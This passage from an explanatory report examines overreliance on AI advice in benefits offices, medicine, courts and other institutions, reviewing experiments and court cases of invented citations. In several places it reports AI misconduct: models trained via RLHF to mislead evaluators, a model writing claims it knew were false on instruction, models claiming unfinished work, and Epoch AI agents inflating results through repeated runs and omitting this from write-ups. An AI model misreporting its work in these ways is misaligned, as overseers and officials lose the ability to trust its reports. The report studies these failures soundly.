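*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more alarming result, but it used language models in place of human judges. The models assessed forecasts of a household's electricity use, some of which were based on corrupted data. They recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a written explanation and 15% with one. The explanations were rated highly for clarity and plausibility, yet they made the checking worse. The experiment can't show how officials would behave, but it is a warning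 to any agency that plans to have one model check another's work.

Developers who rate explanations by how good they seem will therefore miss this problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes instead measuring "error verifiability", which is how well a justification helps users tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### A fraud flag, a legal memo and a case-file summary

An explanation reduces overreliance when it makes finding an error easier than redoing the work. Three examples from public offices show that this depends as much on the kind of mistake as on the document.

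| Document | Mistake | How to find it | Cheaper than redoing the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fraud flag | Any | Work through the claim from the records | No |
| Legal memo with links | An invented case or a false quotation | Open the link | Yes, seconds |
| Legal memo with links | A real case that doesn't support the point | Read the passage in context | Usually, minutes |
| Legal memo with links | A contrary case left out | Research the question again | No |
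| Case-file summary with page references | A misstated fact | Turn to the page | Yes, seconds |
| Case-file summary with page references | An important fact left out | Read the file | No |

The bare flag is the hardest of the three to check, but it could be made easier. In Michigan, many false accusations came from averaging a claimant's quarterly wages over the weeks of the quarter. A flag that showed the assumed weekly wage beside the employer's pay records would have exposed the mistake, much as the highlighted route did in the maze, with one line of arithmetic and no fluent prose.

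Readers can quickly check what the memo and the summary state if the support comes from the source itself. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Participants checked claims that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the claims false. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the claim, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the claim was right.

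Both the paragraphs and the explanation saved time. People given the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as people given the whole article, while people given the explanation accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that this overreliance was worse for complex answers, for which the full article may be the safest support. A summary that supports its claims with quotations from the file should therefore be safer than one that supports them with generated explanations.

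The planted errors were false statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice an omission. Irons and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people who worked from retrieved passages were faster but more likely to miss key information. Quotations and page numbers direct the reader only to passages the summary already covers.

Finding an omission can be very expensive. Suppose an official's time costs £30 an hour and a wrong decision does £1,000 of damage. If a crude tool's flags are wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the mistake is worth up to £200, or more than six hours of work, so redoing the whole claim is worthwhile even though the flag offers no help. If a language model's output is wrong one time in a hundred, the same check is worth only £10, or 20 minutes. That is enough time to open the links in a memo or look up the page references in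 a summary. Reading a 300-page file might take five hours and cost £150, which would be worthwhile at that error rate only if a wrong decision did at least £15,000 of damage.

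## Experiments with officials and trained professionals

Most of the people who accepted wrong answers in the experiments so far were students or online workers with no clients. People who decide for an institution have training, their own information and a reputation to protect, so they may be better at catching a machine's mistakes. They may also be quicker to dismiss good advice, as the more experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were. Researchers have now tested caseworkers, doctors, consultants, civil servants and army cadets, and found many cases of both accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice.

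### Caseworkers with a benefits chatbot

The experiment that most resembles work in a benefits office took place in Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules, based on mistakes that auditors find in real cases. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

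| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots raised average accuracy. But caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76%, when copying every suggestion would have earned them at least 96%. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got about a third of the hard questions wrong.

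Caseworkers also accepted many errors. The next table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Assuming that suggestions never push people away from the answer they recommend, wrong suggestions misled about half of the caseworkers who would otherwise have been right, and correct ones helped slightly more than half of those who would otherwise have been wrong. The caseworkers were therefore almost as easy to mislead as to help, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

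These figures also imply how accurate a chatbot must be to help caseworkers. On hard questions, it helps if it is right more than about one time in six, because caseworkers get so few right unaided. On easy questions, it must be right more than about 81% of the time, because caseworkers already get many more right and bad advice can lead them to change correct answers. The second threshold is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. For comparison, Claude Opus 5 ranks first among the models that the testing company Vals AI has tried on food stamp questions, with 77% right, though a model probably beats its average on the easy ones.

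Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the rate did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They spent about as long on each question with a chatbot (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds). So a better chatbot did not make them more credulous, although the models of checking predict that it would. Jones and colleagues found the same among students who never learned whether their adviser had been right.

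The experiment asked 45 questions in one sitting, so it can't show how months of good answers would affect a caseworker's vigilance. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a 14-week trial of a real chatbot with caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline. Declining use doesn't fit with growing dependence, although the people who kept using the chatbot may have checked it less. The researchers who ran the 45-question experiment also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could check a suggestion only against what they already knew, whereas a caseworker at work could look up the rule.

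### Radiologists who would have done better to copy

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate how likely each patient was to have certain conditions. For some patients the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and based its estimates only on the image. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

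The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to how the radiologists combined the two opinions. In simplified form it is

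$$\log O_{\text{after}} = b\,\log L + d\,\log O_{\text{before}}$$

where $O_{\text{before}}$ is the odds a radiologist gave a condition before seeing the AI's estimate, $O_{\text{after}}$ is the odds afterwards, and $L$ is the strength of the AI's evidence, expressed as a factor that multiplies the odds. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have $b$ and $d$ both equal to 1. The radiologists' weights were about 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for themselves. Evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by ten therefore moved them by a factor of only 1.8.

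The AI's advice sometimes did harm because radiologists counted the same information twice. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of a condition at 40%, and the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. If only 10% of patients have the condition, 30% looks like new evidence for it, so she raises her estimate. But she had already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's lower estimate should probably have brought hers down. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough is still better off.

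As a result, the AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. A chance to earn $120 for accuracy made no significant difference, and neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who would benefit.

This experiment with radiologists is the best evidence that professionals underuse good machines, and it counts against the claim that institutions will defer too much. But the AI gave only probabilities without reasons, as crude software does, so the experiment can't show whether a written argument would have moved the radiologists further. Some of their caution may also have been justified, since the AI lacked the clinical history.

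Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. A hospital that took this advice would act on some of the AI's readings without checking them. This deference would be earned as long as the AI stayed as accurate as it was in the test.

### Doctors and consultants given wrong answers

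Doctors have underused language models too. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

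Unlike that trial, the later *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested advice with planted errors. In it, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictional patients. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, while the rest could consult recommendations in which the researchers had put serious mistakes into three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the recommendations.

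| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in first-choice diagnoses was 18 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice the average, or nearly 30 points even on the unadjusted figures. That is a big effect for doctors who had just learned to distrust such output and were free to ignore it.

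It is less clear how much of the gap was due to deference. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other doctors received. Some doctors might have missed the same diagnoses without ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without the course, so it can't show how much the training helped.

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders scored over 40% higher. The team also set a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. A spreadsheet seemed to give the answer, but interview notes pointed to a different one. Consultants without GPT-4 were right about 84% of the time, and those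 with it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

The consultants had the notes and were able to solve the problem, so the loss is hard to attribute to ignorance. But because the team chose the task to make the model fail, the 19 points measure the damage when a model is wrong, not how often it is wrong. A firm deciding whether to adopt GPT-4 would have to weigh that damage against the gains on all the other tasks. The experiment is more relevant to Vafa and colleagues' concern that people who see a model do well on one kind of task will expect it to do well on another.

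### Civil servants, cadets and judges

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI in government needs to take seriously both officials' biases and the problems of the organisations they work in. They had already run three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, 605 and 904 members of the public judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

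The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again, whether the adviser was human made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It is worrying for a benefits or police system, because officials would be least likely to correct its mistakes about people they already suspected.

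The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. As before, they followed the algorithm no more than the human expert, but this time they showed no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or apply to countries that have had no such scandal.

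The finding of no automation bias is also narrow, since it means only that people treated an algorithm like a human expert. If they deferred heavily to both, an institution would still be acting on unchecked output. The experiments presented the prediction as a bare score, so they tested attitudes to crude software.

Future officers may be more careful than the public with advice from algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on a target identification task. The cadets answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to cognitive bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were American volunteers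 and the public sample came from an earlier survey in nine countries.

Rejecting correct advice can be as dangerous as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

In the American court records, judges often departed from pretrial risk scores, and a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the same. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw a defendant's risk score. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the results in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate.

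Experiments that give a language model's advice to judges, police officers or benefits officials are hard to find. Recent papers on AI and judging tend to test the model as the judge instead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 model set-ups in that role. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) examines whether models rate victims as more moral or favour prestige. Such work can help show whether a model's legal opinion would deserve deference, but it doesn't measure how much deference a judge would give it.

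Without such experiments, nobody can say whether a judge who ignores a bare score would defer to a well-argued memo. Comparing the existing experiments doesn't answer this. The radiologists and Dutch civil servants saw bare figures, while the caseworkers, doctors and consultants saw prose, but they also had different jobs, different tasks and machines of different quality. Attributing the radiologists' caution or the consultants' losses to fluency would require giving the same professionals the same advice in both forms.

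### When professionals follow advice and when they reject it

Professionals may overuse bad machine advice and underuse good advice because they give it the same weight whatever its quality. The caseworkers followed a suggestion about as often whether the chatbot was poor or perfect, and an equation with fixed weights described the radiologists' answers well. If professionals generally behave this way, the loss from ignoring good advice will grow as models improve.

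Feedback could break the habit, as it did for students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Professionals who see how cases turn out might come to trust a good model more over months, and to miss more of its rare mistakes. Caseworkers and benefits officials rarely see how cases turn out, and if they can't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, their deference may not change.

Experience seems to matter less than one would expect, since years in the job predicted little for caseworkers or radiologists. Knowing how reliable one's own judgment is may matter more. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Martin, which found that people with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. Forming an opinion before seeing the advice probably matters too. The cadets gave an answer first, and the radiologists had an X-ray to look at. Only 4% of the caseworkers called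 themselves very familiar with the questions, so they had little to weigh against a confident suggestion.

The evidence on accountability is thin. The radiologists' $120 bonus had no measurable effect. The cadets expect to use such systems in combat, and the Dutch civil servants had just watched a scandal unfold, so both groups had stronger reasons to take care than the radiologists' bonus. However, neither experiment varied those reasons. Fear of blame also pushed some of the officials who used crude software towards accepting its scores.

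None of these experiments varied workload. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had more than 12 minutes for each case and still accepted wrong diagnoses, so people can defer too much even when they aren't rushed. The caseworkers took 37 seconds a question and rejected a lot of correct advice, so people who work quickly don't always defer. An agency could test how a backlog affects its own staff by planting the same errors in quiet and busy weeks.

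## Whether fluent answers show their own mistakes

The caseworkers in Los Angeles could hardly tell a poor chatbot from a perfect one. If the poor chatbot's wrong suggestions had looked different from its right ones, the caseworkers could have rejected more of the wrong ones without learning anything new about food stamps.

A language model that can't answer a question may decline or say that it is unsure, and the official then knows to look elsewhere. It may also give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Only the wrong answers count towards $e$ in the formula for uncaught errors. A new model can therefore make fewer errors than an old one while a larger share of its failures are wrong answers that look right.

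### How often current models are wrong

Developers report error figures in system cards, documents about a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, includes results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in 41 subjects. The model answers without searching the web. It gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and scores nothing for declining. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57.

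That average does not show how often the model was wrong. The table gives four imaginary models' answers to 1,000 questions, and three of the models score 0.57.

| Imaginary model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 570 | 0 | 430 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Moderate | 680 | 110 | 210 | 0.57 | 34% |
| Bold | 785 | 215 | 0 | 0.57 | 100% |
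| Weak | 100 | 300 | 600 | −0.20 | 33% |

If officials accept every answer and correctly research every question the model declines, the cautious model causes no errors but leaves them 430 questions to research, while the bold one causes 215 errors and leaves none. A ministry that cares a lot about wrongful refusals would prefer the cautious model, although the test ranks the two equally. The last column can also mislead, because the weak model declines two thirds of the questions it can't answer but still gives 85 more wrong answers than the bold one, which never declines.

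Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5, released in June, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The average score barely changed. In the table's terms, the new model moved from cautious towards bold. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release, Claude Fable 5 (Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards) had the best factual recall of any model tested by the independent company Artificial Analysis. But it ranked 15th on how often a model declines or admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly. A weak model can do well on that measure, so the 14 models ranked higher did not necessarily make fewer errors.

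These tests use deliberately hard questions, so the error rates are probably higher than an office would see in routine work. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Mythos Preview, the company's April model, answered 70.8% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. On a multilingual test it answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly, the lowest rate in the comparison, but those questions came from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language.

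An official would more often give the model a case file and ask about its contents. Anthropic covers this in an audit in which other AI models look for misconduct across about 4,100 simulated investigations per model. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and other inputs significantly less often than earlier Claude models, and less often claimed to have finished work it hadn't. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a bigger improvement from the June system card. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a less capable class of model, so that comparison reflects differences in size as well as age, but Anthropic also found marked improvement on hallucination between Sonnet 4.6 and its direct successor, Sonnet 5.

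Models seem to be making fewer errors, but their stated confidence has not improved as steadily. In July Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model had information about its own uncertainty that its answers left out, as Steyvers and colleagues had found with models from 2024.

Mythos 5.1 also did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, a test that presses a model to contradict what it has said it believes. Anthropic traces the drop to system prompts, the standing instructions a service's operator gives the model. When these called for a false claim, such as that the moon landing was fake, the model noted in its reasoning that the claim was false but wrote it anyway because it judged the harm to be low. In a public office, the agency or its supplier would write those instructions, so the weakness matters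 most if the agency has an interest in a particular answer.

Most of these figures come from one developer's tests of its own models, and they measure knowledge and honesty more than the quality of finished work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Meanwhile, Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that testers found the November models wrote more clearly than their predecessors.

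### From useless answers to plausible ones

Early language models often made obvious mistakes. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) traced how this changed from 2020 to 2023 across 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The researchers gave the models sums, anagrams, questions about cities and science, and text-editing tasks, each in 15 wordings, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

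Avoidant responses included refusals, but the earliest models often just produced text that no reader could interpret as an answer. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, because avoidance fell sharply and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Models did not decline to answer noticeably more often as questions got harder, and they still failed some questions that people found easy. Users therefore had to check answers at every level of difficulty.

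Zhou and colleagues use addition to illustrate the problem. The first models could not add 20 and 183, so nobody used them for sums. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to use them as calculators, but they got 3913 + 92 wrong. The example is out of date, but it illustrates the habit Vafa and colleagues studied of generalising from success at one task to another.

The researchers also asked people to judge whether the models' responses were right. Participants often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They did well only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are quick to check letter by letter. Most participants were not experts, so an official who knows the rules might do better on a question about benefits.

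One likely cause of the change is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. According to Zhou and colleagues, this training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, on question-answering and programming tasks, RLHF made people worse at spotting the model's errors, because the model had learnt to persuade them even when it was wrong.

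The researchers then repeated the training, this time rewarding the model only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. The model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the training didn't reward good explanations, so the model's explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer that trained only for accuracy could therefore end up with a more accurate model that officials trust less, and a company that sells chatbots has little reason to choose that.

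Soon after the study appeared, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because they picked the examples, these don't show how common the faults were. By 2026 models declined some questions, and testers had begun counting refusals separately from errors. For its ranking, Artificial Analysis uses the proportion of failures that are wrong answers, which is essentially the measure Zhou and colleagues used. A new release can still replace refusals with errors, as happened between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. AA-Omniscience grades only the answers, so it can't show whether people have become better or worse at noticing the wrong ones.

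### Whether a model can tell when it will fail

Sending doubtful cases to a specialist works only if the model can tell which cases are doubtful. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could do than to those they couldn't, so the estimates carried some information. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better than less capable ones at telling the two kinds of task apart. Claude models improved with capability, but most were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

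In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in sequence. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and had an even chance of being able to do each task. Although the models saw their results as they went, they still predicted success more than half the time at the end. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the last contract than on the first, but mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They barely got better at picking them. Similarly, a model that says "I'm not sure" more often is little help to an official if it says so about the wrong cases.

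The third experiment used real software repairs that take many steps, and the researchers asked the models to estimate their chance of success again after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they would fail, so it was a poorer guide to the outcome late in the job than at the start. Several models judged better when asked to reflect on the finished answer.

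The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model that could reason might solve the task before estimating its chances. In the third, some models could reason, but they judged themselves no more accurately than the rest did. People are overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Cash and colleagues, in which language models predicted their own performance on trivia and drawings about as well as people predicted theirs, or better.

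*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that looked at what models write after they have failed. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips to invent a new way of training AI, and compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for speed. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

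Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The methods did little, but both write-ups described them in detail and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the published method during training, built its entry on that method without mentioning it.

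Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups misled by omission without being directly untrue, so the Epoch researchers had to check every result themselves. But the models' working notes disclosed more than their reports. Both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. An agency that keeps such notes and reads a sample of them could catch some omissions without redoing the work.

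### Asking again

An official could also test an answer by asking the same question twice, which exposes errors that vary between attempts. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper about how models fail, found that models become less coherent the longer they reason and act, and that in several settings larger models are less coherent than smaller ones. This makes a model's weak spots harder for an official to learn, and it creates the unpredictability that the contracting paradox requires. But if the answer changes on the second attempt, the official knows that at least one version is wrong.

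Repeated testing also matters when choosing a system. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on a medical education task in which they assessed work rather than taking the test themselves. Several made no errors when they finished but failed outright on one or more runs, so a single trial could have ranked them among the best. These failures were at least easy to see, because the model did not complete the task.

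Asking a second model to check an answer catches fewer mistakes than one might expect. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families scored close to the maximum but gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions, possibly because they had learnt from overlapping data. An agency that used one model to check another would tend to take their agreement as confirmation, and on such questions it would be mistaken.

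### Authority without sources

The easiest way for an answer to expose its mistakes is to link to its source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often answers did this in real conversations with assistants including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They collected 489,283 exchanges, each an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that ended in 2025 and that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. In 368,644 of the exchanges, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

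A detector flagged 31.9% of those answers as invoking an authority, such as research, reports or experts, but a reviewer judged only about two thirds of the inspected matches to be genuine. Correcting for that gives about 21%, which is still around 16 times the 1.33% of answers that contained a web address. Counting hidden links and saved source records as well raised the 1.33% only to 1.46%.

Part of the gap may come from how the conversations were stored. Perplexity is a search assistant that routinely cites sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the data contained a web address. Two fifths of its citation-like answers had no source in the record, though users may have seen some of those sources on screen. The figures also describe assistants from 2023 to 2025, and tools that agencies buy for their staff may link to documents much more often. Even so, mentioning an authority and providing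 a link were almost unrelated in this data, so a reader could not assume that an answer mentioning an authority would also link to a source.

Hedging had little effect on what users did next. After a hedged answer, users were about 10% more likely to ask for support, relative to accepting the answer, and about 4% more likely to dispute it. Everyday hedges probably don't track the chance of a mistake as closely as the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues tested. Grok hedged in 62% of its answers, and readers can't use a warning that appears on most answers to decide which ones to check.

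Users questioned the assistant in 28.7% of the checkable exchanges, either by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing the answer. Biswas and Lin are careful not to read this as the share of answers that people verified. They did not grade the answers, so some users may have wrongly disputed correct ones. A user who typed "Are you sure?" was asking the same system that had made the claim. A user who looked the matter up elsewhere, found that the answer was right and moved on was counted as having accepted it without question. The data includes only answers that received a reply, so it leaves out cases where somebody copied the answer into a letter and closed the window.

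The share of answers that users questioned, like an override rate, doesn't show how often they accepted wrong answers. If one answer in ten was wrong, users could have questioned every wrong one or none of them. The share also varied widely between conversations. In conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Questioning at that rate was much more common in technical help than in writing tasks, perhaps because users can see that a computer program is wrong when it doesn't run.

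### Mistakes in a bare score

The *Nature* study compared language models with earlier language models, which sometimes produced obvious nonsense. Crude software in public offices rarely produced such nonsense. MiDAS always decided whether a claimant had committed fraud, and a false shortfall in Horizon's accounts looked like a real one. So if fluent AI usually gives an answer whether or not it is right, it resembles the systems agencies already had. A model that sometimes declines to answer gives officials a warning that those systems did not.

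The people affected often could not see the errors either. Most of the women in Eticas's audit did not know their VioGén score, and subpostmasters could not inspect the program that reported their shortfalls. Neither the score nor the shortfall came with reasons that the person could dispute.

Crude software's errors were easier to find because it repeated them. In Michigan, once reviewers knew that averaged quarterly wages had caused many of the false accusations, they could look for the same fault in every other file. A language model that misreads one payslip may read the next hundred correctly, so finding one error helps less in finding the rest. This inconsistency might also spare some people, since an intermittent fault would not have accused everyone who lost a job mid-quarter.

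A written decision also gives the claimant factual claims to dispute, which a fraud score of 87 would not. If a model's memo states that she left her job in March, she knows at once whether that is true, and she may be the only person who does. But she can correct the memo only if the agency sends it to her, and she probably won't notice if it leaves out a relevant rule.

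## Court filings with invented citations

In litigation, each side has to give its written arguments to the other, so at least one reader has a strong reason to look for mistakes, whereas a benefits claimant may never receive the memo that decided her benefits. Courts also publish many of their decisions, which makes legal filings a large public record of people trusting language models too much.

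The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions, recounts that the claimant's lawyers had limited access to legal research services and asked ChatGPT for precedents. It supplied at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

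A keyword search of a legal database returns nothing if no matching case exists, but ChatGPT returned invented cases that suited the argument. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes invented citations as rare before language models, so the older research software seldom caused this kind of mistake.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database of these cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found 116 cases in the database in late May 2025. The total reached about 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core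 Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,352 by late April 2026. On 23 November 2026, Robert put the total at 2,334.

A case qualifies if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some rulings in which a judge may have used AI. Each entry is a decision, so a mild warning counts as much as a suspension, and one lawyer can account for several entries.

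Counts for a given month rise over time because decisions take time to reach the database. On 25 May 2025 Willison counted 20 cases for that month, and two weeks later eDiscovery Today (2025) counted 39. Some of the gap comes from the last six days of May, but the lag also shows over longer periods. The database held about 712 cases in late December 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203 as of October 2026, of which 1,264 date from 2026. The other 939 date from earlier years, so more than 200 cases were added after their year had ended.

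No one can calculate an error rate from the database, because the number of filings written with AI is unknown. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or one per 42,000 cases. The comparison by Clio, which sells software to law firms, makes AI look more reliable than it is. Many of the 40 million cases must have ended without a written legal argument, let alone one written with AI, and the 955 include only mistakes that a court noticed and wrote about.

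### Who files them

Most of the American entries involve people without lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries, 885 involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained proven or suspected AI errors. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side made the error in 56% of the cases and the defendant's side in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's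 AI tools.

These figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn had no figures for how many briefs small firms file overall, and she describes the profession as dominated by small practices. Large firms may also make the same mistakes but catch them before filing, since they can pay for research subscriptions and for junior staff to check citations. If so, large and small firms differ in their procedures, and their lawyers may trust AI equally.

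### Fines and suspensions

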